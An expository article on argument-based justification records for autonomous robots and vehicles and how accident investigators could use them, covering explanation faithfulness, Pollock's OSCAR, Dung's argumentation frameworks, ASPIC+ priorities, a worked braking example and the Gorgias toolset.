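# Argument-based justifications for autonomous systems' decisions, and their use after accidents

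## What does an accident investigator want to know about a machine's decision?

Some robots, vehicles and software agents choose what to do by building arguments for and against the actions open to them, then carrying out an action whose supporting argument survives. An argument-based justification is the record of those arguments. The method comes from formal argumentation, a branch of logic and artificial intelligence that studies how conflicting arguments defeat one another. Its proponents expect the records to be useful after accidents, because an investigator could read in them why the machine acted as it did. Many robots and automated vehicles rely instead on neural networks trained from data, which leave no such record.

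In a hypothetical accident, a delivery robot on a path shared by cyclists and pedestrians swerves to the right and hits a cyclist who was overtaking it. The operator hands over the robot's log, which records its position ten times a second and every command the software sent to the motors.

From the logged positions, an investigator can work out the robot's speed and when it left its line. The motor commands show that the software ordered the turn, and comparing them with the positions shows that the wheels carried it out, which rules out a jammed wheel. But the log doesn't show why the software ordered the turn. It may have registered a dog ahead and steered around it, or mistaken a shadow for a dog. It may have registered the cyclist as well, but predicted that she would stay behind. Each explanation fits the same positions and commands, and each calls for a different repair. Camera footage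 would show that the cyclist was in view, but not whether the software had registered her.

### The questions a review asks

Investigators in aviation and other safety-critical industries ask three questions: what happened, why did it happen, and what change would prevent a repeat? The purpose is to learn, and aviation keeps these investigations separate from any inquiry into blame or liability. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) applied the three questions to robots in *Robot Accident Investigation*. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) had volunteers use witness testimony and robot data to try to answer the same questions after a staged accident with a wearable robot.

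When a machine chooses its own actions, the question of why it acted can be divided into six smaller ones. Five come from *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Langley, Meadows and colleagues, 2017), which describes a hypothetical robot being debriefed after a mission. The robot should be able to state which alternatives it considered, what it expected of each, why it preferred the one it took, where events departed from the plan, and what it would have done in other circumstances. Winikoff's *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems* adds the question of why a system believed something, where a belief is a statement that the software treats as true when it selects an action.

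| Question | For the delivery robot | Can an investigator answer it from the log? |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | When, where and how sharply did the robot turn? | Yes, for the robot's own movements |
| Why did it happen? | What led the software to order the turn? | Only far enough to exclude a jammed wheel |
| What did the system believe? | Had the software registered a dog, a cyclist, both or neither? | No |
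| Which alternatives did it consider? | Did the software evaluate braking? | No |
| Why did it reject them? | Did something count against braking, such as a pedestrian close behind? | No |
| What change would prevent a repeat? | A better detector, a different ranking of rules, a lower speed? | No, because the repair depends on the missing answers |

The wording of a question affects what the record must contain. Drawing on research in the social sciences, Winikoff notes that people mostly ask "why" with a contrast in mind. An investigator who asks "Why did it swerve instead of braking?" wants to know what led to one outcome rather than the other. In a counterfactual question, such as "What would it have done if the path ahead had been clear?", the investigator changes a condition and asks what the outcome would have been. To explain why the robot did not brake, an investigator needs either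 a record that lists braking as an option or a way to rerun the decision process.

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) gives a small example of a sufficient record. A rover on its way to Waypoint B changes course and drives to Waypoint C. Its software had formed the belief, based on a sensor reading, that an obstacle lay on the route to B, and had changed the plan because the rover must not collide with obstacles. The software therefore already holds the information needed to answer the operator's question of why the rover went to C instead of B. The system could also supply an image of the obstacle so that the operator can check the belief.

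### Arguments, controllers and explanations

The rover's answer is an argument. It has premises, inference steps that link them, and a conclusion, which may be a belief or an action. The delivery robot's software might have reasoned similarly. Its premises would be that an object lies on the path two metres ahead, that the object is not moving, that the strip to the right is free, and that the robot should steer around a stationary object when there is free space beside it. Its conclusion would be to steer right. A counterargument would start from the premise that a cyclist is coming up on the right and conclude that the robot should brake. Suppose the software settles such conflicts by a ranking, or priority. If it stores the whole network of arguments, counterarguments and priorities from which it derived the turn, that network is a justification structure.

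A learned controller leaves nothing of the kind behind. Engineers train it on data, and the result is a mapping from inputs to actions that nobody has written as readable rules. An investigator could have every number that passed through the network in the second before the collision and still find no statement about a cyclist. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026), whose proposed remedy is a decision record that includes the rejected alternatives, claims that after an incident with such a robot, investigators cannot reconstruct why it made a specific decision. This is a fair description of what the network itself records, but it goes too far if it means that an investigator can learn nothing, since researchers can probe a trained network from outside.

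An explanation of a learned controller's decision therefore has to come from outside the controller. A post hoc explanation is constructed after the decision by something other than the process that made it, such as a second program that has learned to write sentences about the first one's outputs. If the robot derived its turn from the arguments in a justification structure, an account that an investigator reads off that structure is not post hoc in this sense, even a month after the crash.

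The investigator needs a faithful explanation, one that states what actually produced the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They describe a judge who sees a program's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes for the program's real reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, because it has legal consequences. A post hoc explanation can still be faithful, but somebody has to show that it is, which is hard. Researchers cannot observe a language model's decision process directly, so they use indirect tests that rest on differing assumptions (*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 2026). *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought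 Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) repeats Lipton's earlier warning that developers can optimise post hoc explanations for plausibility and so hide a flawed process. Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, argued that plausible rationalisations should not count as explanations at all, and that opaque policies trained on large data sets are therefore inadequate.

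### Cause, reason and good reason

Someone who asks why a robot swerved may want the cause of the swerve, the system's reason for it, or a good reason for it. Philosophers make much the same distinctions about human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* uses the example of Othello, who kills Desdemona in the false belief that she has been unfaithful. The fact that he believes this explains the killing. His reason, as he sees it, is her infidelity, but she was never unfaithful and nothing justifies the killing.

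The cause of a robot's movement is whatever brought it about, including things like low sun on the camera lens. The system's reason is narrower and consists only of the premises from which the software derived the action. Calling these premises a reason describes their role in the derivation and does not imply that the system has a mind. A good reason is a consideration that actually favoured the action, whether or not it appeared anywhere in the software.

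The cause of a machine's action, the machine's reason for it and a good justification for it often coincide, so people confuse them. If the steering jams, there is a cause but no reason. If the software mistakes a shadow for a dog, there is a reason, but it is a bad one. Suppose a child had run onto the path, so that swerving was the right thing to do, but a learned controller swerved because of a painted line on the ground. An explanation that cites the child would justify the swerve but misstate why the robot made it. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Camburu that distinguishes accurately describing a model's decision process from giving a sound argument for the task. An investigator who accepted the explanation about the child would leave the fault in place, and every other robot of that model would keep swerving at painted lines.

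People can disagree about whether a reason was good. The encyclopedia discusses a man who has ordered a gin and tonic but is facing an identical-looking glass of petrol. Objectivists hold that he has no reason to drink it, because only the facts count, while perspectivists hold that he has one, given what he reasonably believes. The same disagreement arises in the shadow case. Nothing in the facts favoured the swerve, but it may have been sensible given the information in the software. If it was, the fault to repair is in perception, not in the rules for choosing actions. The reviewer needs both verdicts to help prevent a repeat.

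Decisions are also judged against norms. Langley describes a driver who speeds and runs red lights to get a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital, and later defends himself by ranking a life above traffic law. A listener can believe his account of his reasons and still reject that ranking. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) observes that after an accident involving an automated vehicle, a decision to overtake or yield must be justified under existing law. A truthful account of the software's reasoning does not provide that justification by itself.

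### Whose argument?

An accident review can involve three kinds of argument, made by the machine, its manufacturer and the investigator. The machine's software builds its argument just before the machine acts, and that argument ends in an action, such as steering right. The manufacturer's argument ends in a claim about the product, for example that the robot is acceptably safe on shared paths. Rushby explains in *Computer Science meets Philosophy* that engineers call this sort of structured argument, from evidence to claims, an assurance case. The investigator's argument comes after the accident and ends in a claim about its cause.

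Winfield, Winkle and colleagues recommend a why-because graph for the investigator's argument. This is a diagram that traces an accident back through the factors that produced it. Each link has to pass a counterfactual test, which requires that the event would not have occurred without the factor. Their worked example, also invented, is about an elderly woman called Rose, who falls in her kitchen while her care robot fails to raise the alarm. The graph leads back to a lost wireless connection with the sensors in her home, the robot's distance from her, an alarm bracelet she had forgotten to put on, and robot sensors that a cleaner had almost certainly damaged with disinfectant.

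Very little of this would have appeared in an argument produced by the robot. The robot registered no fall, so its software had no reason to construct an argument about one, and the disinfectant was part of the cleaning routine. The fictional investigators reached their conclusion from ordinary logs and interviews, without any record of the robot's reasoning. Research on argument-based justification concerns the machine's argument, which is separate from the investigator's and the manufacturer's. A justification structure can serve as evidence in the investigator's argument. It can also weaken the manufacturer's, for example if the manufacturer claimed that the robot detects cyclists within ten metres and the structure contains no premise about one three metres away. But it can't replace either argument.

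### The claim, and two doubts

Giancola, Bringsjord and colleagues (2020) argued for such records in *Adjudication of Symbolic & Connectionist Arguments in Autonomous-Driving AI*, writing about the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. They wanted cars to choose actions through arguments that set out each inference, so that a justification, and hence an explanation, is available. When things go wrong, they concluded, "it will be clearer why they went wrong" and which component is to blame. This was a prediction, since as far as they knew, no system with all the properties they listed existed at the time.

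Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, expect that certification may require reports on accidents and near misses, and they want those reports to explain a system's choice by the information it had and the goal it was pursuing. Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, point to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, after which people had to tell deliberate misconduct from malfunction. They propose one argumentation framework for both choosing an action and explaining it. Much of the case for argument-based justifications depends on this double use, because if the arguments determine the action, anyone who reads them can see how the decision was made.

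Winikoff uses an invented scenario to show what success might look like. A self-driving car has hit a pedestrian, and an investigator asks it why it did not stop. The answer is that another car was close behind and no alternative manoeuvre was possible. The investigator asks more about the manoeuvres and eventually finds that the system had prioritised avoiding the cars around it, because its image-processing module had failed to classify the pedestrian, who was half hidden by packages, as human. Real systems may not be able to match this.

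An investigator wants to know whether the recorded arguments caused the action. A robot might have one module that produces arguments while a separate learned controller moves the wheels, in which case the record would be a post hoc explanation. Even when arguments do select the action, other components take part. Winikoff describes a decision not to stop that involves three components. The sensing and control component decides against braking because there is a car behind, the rules reject a lane change, and the planner chooses to slow down and hit the obstacle as the least bad option. He leaves open what an explanation should look like when no single component is responsible, and how anyone could verify that it is authentic. One check, similar to the test for a why-because graph, is to delete a recorded premise, run the software again on the same inputs, and see whether the action changes.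 If a robot still swerves after a premise about a dog is deleted, that premise was not needed for the swerve.

The other question is whether the premises are any easier to inspect than a network. On a public path, most of them come from sensors and trained perception networks. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge the corresponding limit in their own work, which uses logic to verify the choices that an agent's software can make. To verify the system in its surroundings, they would have to establish □¬bad, which means "at all future moments, nothing bad happens". They instead establish □**B**¬bad, which means "at all future moments, the agent believes that nothing bad happens". A robot that never detects the cyclist can satisfy the second formula even as it hits her.

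Winikoff's investigator reaches the same limit. The inquiry ends with a module that misclassified a pedestrian, and if that module is a neural network, explaining the error again means explaining a learned system. An advocate of argument-based justifications can reply that getting this far is still valuable. An investigator who knows that the turn depended on the premise "the strip to the right is free" can check that premise against the camera footage and the cyclist's testimony, which nobody can do with a steering angle and a few million network weights. This is a good reply when the mistake is in a premise that someone can read, but it is weaker when the network passed on nothing about the cyclist, because the record then contains no false statement about her.

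## How does an argumentation system represent its reasons for an action?

An investigator can check the premise "the strip to the right is free" only if the software stored it, along with the conclusion it supported and anything that counted against that conclusion. John Pollock (1940–2009), an American philosopher, designed one of the first systems that keep such a record. He came to this work from the theory of knowledge. Very little of what people believe about the world follows deductively from what they see, so they have to draw conclusions they may later need to withdraw.

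Philosophers call this kind of reasoning defeasible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, the premises of a good defeasible argument support its conclusion, but the conclusion can be false even when the premises are true. The delivery robot would be reasoning this way if it mistook a shadow for a dog.

### Pollock's inference graph

Pollock put his theory into a working program, OSCAR, which he intended as the reasoning part of an autonomous agent. Researchers have since used it to analyse an air crash. In *OSCAR*, Pollock (2007) described two ways an inference can fail. A rebutting defeater is an argument for the opposite conclusion. An undercutting defeater attacks the inference and leaves the conclusion open. His example of an undercutting defeater is red lighting on an object that looks red. Anyone who knows about the lights should stop inferring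 that the object is red, but has no reason to think it is some other colour.

In an accident review, a rebuttal and an undercut would suggest different repairs. A rebuttal means the software had evidence for two incompatible accounts of the world, while an undercut means it had evidence that one of its sources might be unreliable.

*Epistemic Cognition*, a chapter of the OSCAR manual, describes how OSCAR stores its reasoning as a graph. Each node holds a statement and a label that marks it as a percept, a desire or the result of an inference. Each inference is a link that records the node it supports, the nodes it starts from, the rule that licenses it, a strength between 0 and 1, and every node that could defeat it. Each node also points to the inferences that use it. These records make it possible to trace a conclusion back to the percepts behind it and to find everything that depended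 on a faulty percept.

The program must then work out which nodes to accept. Prakken and Horty, in *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument*, describe the method Pollock used in the mid-1990s, which labels nodes "in" or "out". Percepts and given facts are in. An inferred node is in if all the nodes that directly support it are in and all its defeaters are out. It is out if one of its supporting nodes is out or one of its defeaters is in. When two nodes defeat each other, more than one labelling can satisfy these rules. A node that is in under every such labelling is undefeated, one that is in under none is defeated outright, and the rest are provisionally defeated.

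Suppose a warehouse robot has to fetch a red box. It sees a box that looks red, infers that the box is red, and infers from this that it has found the right one. Then a sensor reports red lighting in the aisle. OSCAR looks for links whose defeaters have changed status and finds the one from "looks red" to "is red". It recalculates the support for the node at the end of that link, and for everything inferred from that node, using only undefeated links. There are none, so support for "the box is red" and "this is the right box" drops to zero. "The box looks red" keeps its support because the box still looks red. If the robot later learns that the lighting sensor is broken, the same procedure restores both conclusions.

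Each node in OSCAR's graph stores only its present support and its support before the last update. To find out what OSCAR accepted three seconds before a crash, an investigator would need copies of the graph saved while the system was running.

Pollock also gave arguments strengths. In his 1990s version, an argument is as strong as its weakest premise or rule, and a defeater that is weaker than its target has no effect. He later experimented with letting weaker defeaters reduce the support for stronger conclusions, but Prakken and Horty quote him as unsure whether he had got this right.

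OSCAR can print an argument as numbered lines, each with the rule and earlier lines used to derive it. The examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The OSCAR Project* are textbook logic exercises, and the entry describes expressiveness as a problem for the system. OSCAR seems never to have handled logical operators for what someone knows or believes, which a driver has to reason about when judging whether a cyclist has noticed the car.

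Wolfgang Spohn raised a more basic objection, reported in the encyclopedia's article on defeasible reasoning. He argued that the only standard for Pollock's rules is intuition about how a reasonable person would respond in each case. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to treat an undefeated conclusion as justified. It matters less when the graph is used as evidence, because a graph built from badly chosen rules still shows which rules produced the conclusion.

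### Dung's abstract framework

Pollock had to specify what an argument contains before he could determine which arguments survived. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, left out the contents and asked what follows from the pattern of attacks alone. He wanted to formalise the saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. In his example, two people from warring countries argue over who is blocking negotiations. The first says that his government cannot negotiate with one that does not recognise it. The second replies that the first government does not recognise the second either, so neither person is ahead. The first then says that the other side is a terrorist government, which would justify refusing recognition, and he wins if the second has no answer.

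An argumentation framework is a pair (AR, attacks), where AR is a set of arguments and attacks ⊆ AR × AR says which argument attacks which. Dung defines the rest from these two ingredients:

- A set S is conflict-free if no argument in S attacks an argument in S.
- S defends an argument X if, for every argument Y that attacks X, some argument in S attacks Y. Dung's own phrase is that X is acceptable with respect to S.
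- S is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains.
- F(S) = {X ∈ AR : S defends X}. The grounded extension is the least fixed point of F, meaning the smallest set G for which F(G) = G.

With finitely many arguments, applying F repeatedly from the empty set produces the grounded extension. F(∅) contains the arguments that nothing attacks. The next application adds the arguments that those defend, and so on until a round adds nothing. In the quarrel between governments, the first round adds the terrorism argument because nothing attacks it. The second round adds the first speaker's opening argument, because the terrorism argument defends it by attacking the second speaker's reply.

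The grounded and preferred extensions can differ. In a standard example from logic, Richard Nixon was a Quaker, which suggests that he was a pacifist, and a Republican, which suggests that he was not. The two arguments attack each other, and no other argument attacks either. Each argument has only itself as a defence against the other, so neither can be accepted unless it already has been, and the grounded extension is empty. There are two preferred extensions, each containing one of the arguments. Dung proved that every framework has at least one preferred extension, though it may be empty.

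Pollock's methods match these definitions. Dung proved that Pollock's 1987 method gives the grounded extension as long as no argument defeats itself. Prakken and Horty cite a later proof that Pollock's mid-1990s method corresponds to preferred extensions. Pollock changed methods mainly because of arguments that defeat themselves, such as a witness's testimony that he cannot be believed.

The newer method's result can depend, strangely, on whether a ring of arguments that attack one another has an even or odd number of members. Prakken and Horty imagine two witnesses, Albert and Bob, who each call the other unreliable, while Albert and a third man, Donald, disagree about whether a suspect hit the victim. The method accepts neither Albert's account nor Donald's. In a second version, Albert calls Bob unreliable, Bob calls Carole unreliable and Carole calls Albert unreliable. The method now accepts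 Donald's account, only because the ring has three members instead of two. Pollock came to see this as a defect, but Trevor Bench-Capon has replied that an even ring is a dilemma and an odd ring a paradox, so they may deserve different treatment. The same pattern could occur in a vehicle whose diagnostic modules can report one another as faulty. The grounded extension does not depend on the ring's size in this way, because it accepts neither Albert's account nor Donald's in either case.

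### Rules, premises and priorities

Dung's framework takes the arguments and attacks as given, but an investigator also wants to know what each argument contained and why it attacked another. Structured argumentation systems supply this information by building the arguments from rules. In *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, Modgil and Prakken describe one general scheme for such systems. A designer provides premises, strict rules and defeasible rules. A strict rule, written p → q, guarantees its conclusion, while a defeasible rule, written p ⇒ q, only creates a presumption. An argument is a tree of rules with premises at the bottom and a conclusion at the top.

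Other arguments can attack a premise of this tree (undermining), the conclusion of a defeasible step (rebutting), or the application of a defeasible rule (undercutting). An undercutting argument concludes that a named rule does not apply in the present case, so each defeasible rule that can be undercut needs a name. No argument can attack a strict step or a premise that the designer has declared an axiom.

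The choice of axioms determines whether a system can dispute conclusions drawn from its sensors. If an engineer enters "there is a dog on the path" as an axiom whenever the camera software reports a dog, no argument in the system can dispute that the dog is there. The engineer can instead enter "the camera software reports a dog" as the axiom and use a defeasible rule to infer that there is a dog. Low sun or a dirty lens can then count against the inference.

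Priorities, which might reflect the reliability of different sensors, settle some of the conflicts. Modgil and Prakken count an attack as successful, or a defeat, unless the target is stronger than the attacker, and then apply Dung's definitions to the defeats. An undercutting attack, however, succeeds whatever the priorities are. Modgil and Prakken (2018), in *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences*, argue that an undercutting argument already expresses a preference for not drawing the inference, and that a ranking which cancelled it would contradict that preference. In OSCAR, by contrast, an undercutting defeater must also be at least as strong as its target.

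An argument can contain both strong and weak rules, so a system also needs a principle for ranking whole arguments. Modgil and Prakken give the example of a professor who snores in the library. Snoring counts as misbehaviour, and one rule denies access to people who misbehave, but another lets professors keep their access. Suppose that the rule against misbehaviour outranks the professors' rule, but the step from snoring to misbehaviour is weaker than both. The last-link principle compares only the final rule of each argument, so the professor has to leave. The weakest-link principle compares the weakest rule in each argument, so he can stay.

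A second example has the same structure but a different subject. Someone born in Scotland is probably Scottish, and Scots probably like whisky, but this person is a fitness enthusiast, and fitness enthusiasts probably don't like it. The weakest-link principle gives the more sensible answer here, because doubt about an early step should carry through to the conclusion. Last-link seems to suit reasoning about norms, while weakest-link seems to suit reasoning about facts. A vehicle's argument for braking usually combines a factual conclusion about where something is going with a norm about what to do. The choice of principle can therefore change the action, so a justification structure should record which one the system used.

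Assumption-based argumentation, which Bondarenko, Toni and Kowalski developed after Dung's work, builds each argument from rules and assumptions. Each assumption has a stated contrary, and an argument can attack another only by deriving the contrary of one of its assumptions. For example, an argument for braking might assume that the tracking software is reliable, and an argument about reflections would attack it by concluding that the software is unreliable. An investigator can therefore use the list of assumptions to find everything that the system allows to be disputed.

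In Gorgias, a third system, priorities are themselves conclusions that need arguments. One rule may give braking priority over continuing, a second may reverse this on a motorway, and a third may determine which of the two applies. An investigator can then examine why a priority applied, whereas a fixed ranking would show only that it did.

### Arguments for actions

An argument for an action needs more parts than an argument for a belief. A common scheme has five: in this situation, this action would bring about this result, which would achieve this goal, which serves this value. In the argument for braking, an object is moving into the lane, braking would stop the vehicle short of it, the goal is to avoid a collision, and the value is people's safety. An argument for continuing might be that the object is standing at the roadside, the vehicle would pass it at a steady speed, the goal is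 to keep traffic flowing, and the value is progress or the safety of the driver behind.

Critics can dispute the facts behind each part. The object may not be moving, the road may be too wet for the vehicle to stop in time, or steering may achieve the same goal at less risk. But two arguments for incompatible actions can attack each other even when all their facts are right, and the system then needs a ranking of values to choose between them. In a value-based framework, an attack fails if the target serves a value that ranks above the attacker's. If safety ranks above progress, an argument from progress cannot defeat an argument from safety, even if all its premises are true.

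Duties can play the same role as values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to David Ross, who wrote in 1930 about prima facie obligations. Each obligation gives a good but defeasible reason to think one ought to fulfil it. A vehicle would ordinarily follow a duty to stay out of the oncoming lane, but a duty to avoid a child in the road could override it.

Besides defeat, a system can settle such conflicts by weighing the arguments for and against each option, as Fox and Krause (2013) proposed in *Symbolic Decision Theory and Autonomous Systems*, a revised version of a 1991 keynote. They store each argument as a triple of the proposition, a sign such as "supported" or "opposed", and the grounds, which name the facts and theories behind it. Their simplest procedure adds up the arguments and picks the option with the best ratio of pros to cons. As evidence that a system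 can do without precise numbers, they cite a comparison on about 400 patients with one of five gastrointestinal conditions. Simple rules were about as accurate as a probabilistic method, at around 70%, and needed only half as much symptom data.

That result comes from medical diagnosis, where a doctor can check the answer, so it is weak evidence about driving. Counting could also let three weak arguments for continuing override one strong argument for braking, and an engineer could change the verdict by splitting one reason into two. Dung's framework avoids this drawback because the number of arguments for an action makes no difference if a single accepted argument defeats them all.

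A second difference between beliefs and actions is that a reasoner can always withhold belief, as a cautious one does when the evidence about Nixon is evenly balanced. A moving vehicle has to act, because doing nothing means continuing at the same speed. Pollock therefore had OSCAR adopt plans provisionally and withdraw a plan if it withdrew a belief that the plan relied on. To choose between rival plans, however, he compared their expected values, and Prakken and Horty do not count this later work as argumentation. A record of such a choice would include expected values as well as arguments.

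### A braking decision worked through

Suppose an automated vehicle approaches an object near the edge of its lane. A detector locates the object in each camera frame, and a tracker estimates its path from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The software builds four arguments.

| Argument | Premise | Conclusion | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The detector finds the object in the same place in successive frames | The object is stationary, so continue | B |
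| B | The track runs towards the lane | The object is moving into the lane, so brake | A |
| C | The lidar is picking up strong reflections | The track is unreliable here | B |
| D | The radar shows the same motion | The reflections are no reason to distrust this track | C |

A and B rebut each other. C undercuts B because its conclusion is that the track is a poor guide to where the object is going, not that the object is stationary. D undercuts C in turn, because reflections are a reason to distrust a track based on lidar alone, but this track now has independent support.

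Giving B priority over A cancels A's attack on B, which leaves B attacking A, C attacking B and D attacking C. Nothing attacks D, so F(∅) = {D}. The next round adds B, because its only remaining attacker is C and D attacks C. A stays out because nothing in {D} attacks B, so F({D}) = {D, B}. Applying F again changes nothing, since {D, B} doesn't defend A against B or C against D. The grounded extension is {D, B} and the vehicle brakes.

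Without the priority, A's attack on B counts again. F still adds D first, and D defeats C, but B now has a second attacker, A. F stops at {D} because nothing in {D} attacks A, which would let F add B, or attacks B, which would let F add A. The software has accepted that the reflections do not discredit the track but still has no verdict on whether to brake. The preferred extensions are {D, A} and {D, B}, because A and B can each defend themselves against the other once D has defeated C.

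Finally, if we remove the radar argument, nothing attacks C, so C is accepted first. C attacks B, A's only attacker, so A is accepted next. The result is {C, A}, and the vehicle continues.

| Case | Grounded extension | Preferred extensions | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four arguments, B has priority over A | {D, B} | {D, B} | Brake |
| All four arguments, no priority | {D} | {D, A} and {D, B} | No verdict |
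| No radar argument, with or without the priority | {C, A} | {C, A} | Continue |

The last case is suspect because A prevails by default. C removes the only argument against continuing, but gives no reason to think that the object is standing still. Ranking B above A does not help, because C is an undercutter and defeats B whatever the ranking. A careful engineer would add another argument, such as one for slowing down whenever an object near the lane has an unreliable track.

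OSCAR could produce a different result from the same arguments. If C were weaker than B, C would have no effect, so B would defeat A and the vehicle would brake even without the radar. The software would then accept both that the track is unreliable and a conclusion it drew from the track, although braking may look safer. Modgil and Prakken rule this out because they never count a set of arguments as conflict-free if one attacks another, even when a priority stops the attack from succeeding as a defeat.

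Labelling the arguments A and B also leaves out where the priority comes from. The arguments conflict over both whether the object is moving and what the vehicle should do. Suppose the engineers rank the rule for braking above the rule for continuing but don't specify whether the tracker is more reliable than the detector. In ASPIC+, the software compares two arguments at the point where they conflict. The ranking of the braking rule doesn't apply to the conflict over movement, so the part of A that concludes "the object is stationary" would still defeat the part of B that concludes "it is moving into the lane", and B would stay out of the grounded extension. To make the vehicle brake when the object only might be moving, engineers need a rule whose premise is that it might be moving.

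### What it costs to decide

The grounded extension can be computed quickly. With n arguments, each round adds at least one argument or the process stops, so there are at most n productive rounds. Each round requires checking at most n² attacks, so the total is on the order of n³ steps. Better algorithms take time roughly proportional to the number of attacks. For 200 arguments, n³ is 8 million steps, which take an ordinary processor core milliseconds.

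Preferred extensions can take far more computation. If 40 arguments form 20 separate pairs, and the two arguments in each pair attack each other, there are 2²⁰ preferred extensions, which is more than a million. A program does not always need to list them all, and in this example it is easy to see which arguments belong to at least one extension or to all of them. In general, though, deciding whether an argument belongs to at least one preferred extension is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Deciding whether it belongs to all of them is Π₂ᵖ-complete, which computer scientists believe is even harder.

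Good solvers handle many practical cases quickly, but a vehicle that has to decide within milliseconds needs a guaranteed time limit, which makes the grounded extension the natural choice. It will sometimes return no verdict, as when B has no priority, so the designers also need a fallback such as gentle braking. Preferred extensions would still require a fallback, because they offer both actions without selecting one.

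All of this assumes that the software has finished building its arguments, which it never does in a rich enough logic. Pollock wanted OSCAR to reason in full first-order logic, where no procedure can decide in general whether an argument for a given conclusion exists. OSCAR therefore computes each status from the arguments it has built so far and revises it when it builds more. Pollock called this reasoning doubly defeasible, because either new information or further reasoning about the old can overturn a conclusion.

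If the deadline falls after the vehicle builds C but before it builds D, the vehicle continues, even though the radar reading was already in memory. A record of only the final set of arguments would make this look like a missing sensor reading. To tell slow reasoning from missing data, an investigator would need to know when each premise arrived and when the software completed each argument. Designers can avoid endless argument building by using a fixed, finite set of rules without first-order variables. Pollock thought such logics too weak for a generally intelligent agent, but they may be enough for choosing among a handful of manoeuvres.

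### What a current toolset stores

Gorgias has been freely available on the web since 2003. Kakas, Moraitis and Spanoudakis report in *Gorgias* (2019) that it has been applied in areas including medical support, network security and business computing. They now offer it through a commercial platform, which they describe in *rAIson* (Moraitis, Spanoudakis and Kakas, 2026). A developer answers questions in ordinary language about the available options and the scenarios that favour each one, and the platform translates the answers into Gorgias rules.

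One example is an agent that negotiates a salary. One rule supports refusing an offer close to the expected salary, and another supports accepting it. A default preference favours refusing. A second preference favours accepting if planned raises would bring the salary well above the expected level within two years. When both preferences apply, they conflict, so a further rule ranks the second above the default, and the agent accepts.

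The platform stores the options, the scenarios, the arguments that connect them, the preferences between arguments and the preferences between preferences. It also stores which options exclude each other. When Gorgias reaches a decision, it can trace the arguments and preferences it used and the data they relied on. This trace can be used to build an answer to a "why" question. Moraitis and colleagues say the platform supports several dozen options and several hundred decision rules, with several thousand lines of generated code.

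The vendors also promise "absolute reliability" in reasoning, a claim they have an interest in making. It covers only whether conclusions follow from the stored rules, so a badly chosen preference would still reliably produce the wrong decision. They give no response times, and none of the applications they cite controls a vehicle, although Moraitis (2019), in *On the Use of Computational Argumentation for Real World Applications*, included autonomous driving in a seminar talk on the wider field.

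Developers using rAIson in a vehicle would also have to decide where the recorded reasoning begins. An agent sends the platform a list of the scenario elements that currently hold and gets back the options the policy allows. If the vehicle's perception software sent only "an object is moving into the lane", the recorded reasoning would start from that statement. It would include the tracker, the reflections and the radar only if the developers had written rules about them too.

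## How is a "why" question answered from the recorded arguments?

A complete argument graph may contain the answers to many questions about a decision, but it is too large to be an answer itself. While a vehicle brakes for an object, its software may also build arguments about the route, the speed limit and the battery. Borg and Bex (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions*, call a framework together with its extensions a global explanation, because it covers everything the system can conclude. Someone who asks why the vehicle braked wants a local explanation, which covers only that conclusion, so a method has to select the relevant part of the graph.

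The braking example from the previous section is small enough to test such methods by hand. Argument B (the object is moving into the lane, so brake) ranks above argument A (the object is stationary, so continue). This ranking leaves three attacks: B attacks A, C (reflections make the track unreliable) attacks B, and D (the radar shows the same motion) attacks C. The software accepts D and B, so the vehicle brakes.

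### Selecting the arguments that matter

The set of accepted arguments is not yet an explanation. Suppose the software also accepts an argument W, which concludes that the washer fluid is low. Nothing attacks W, so the grounded extension becomes {D, B, W}, although the washer fluid had nothing to do with the braking. Fan and Toni (2015), in *On Computing Explanations in Argumentation*, made the general point that existing definitions identify acceptable arguments without giving a justification for any particular one. They proposed a stricter notion, related admissibility, which adds a test of relevance. An argument X "r-defends" an argument Y if at least one of these conditions holds:

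- X is Y itself.
- X attacks an argument that attacks Y.
- X r-defends some argument Z, and Z r-defends Y.

A set is related admissible if it is admissible and all its members r-defend one particular member, which Fan and Toni call the topic. An explanation of Y is a related admissible set with Y as its topic.

For the question "why brake?", the topic is B. B r-defends itself, and D r-defends B by attacking C. Nothing attacks D, so no further defenders are needed. {B, D} is admissible, but {B} alone isn't, because nothing in it attacks C. W is left out because it r-defends only itself. The answer is that the vehicle braked because the object's track ran towards the lane and the radar showed the same motion.

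A decision can have several explanations. Suppose the camera also shows the motion, a dirty-lens warning undercuts the camera's evidence, and a record that the washers have just run counters the warning. The software could then defend B with the radar argument alone, or with the camera and washer arguments together. Fan and Toni call an explanation minimal if no other has fewer arguments, and compact if removing arguments from it never leaves another explanation. The radar explanation is both. The camera explanation is compact but not minimal, because it needs one more argument. A verbose explanation includes all the reasons, and an accident investigator should probably ask for that one, because the shortest explanation would not show that the braking did not depend on the radar alone.

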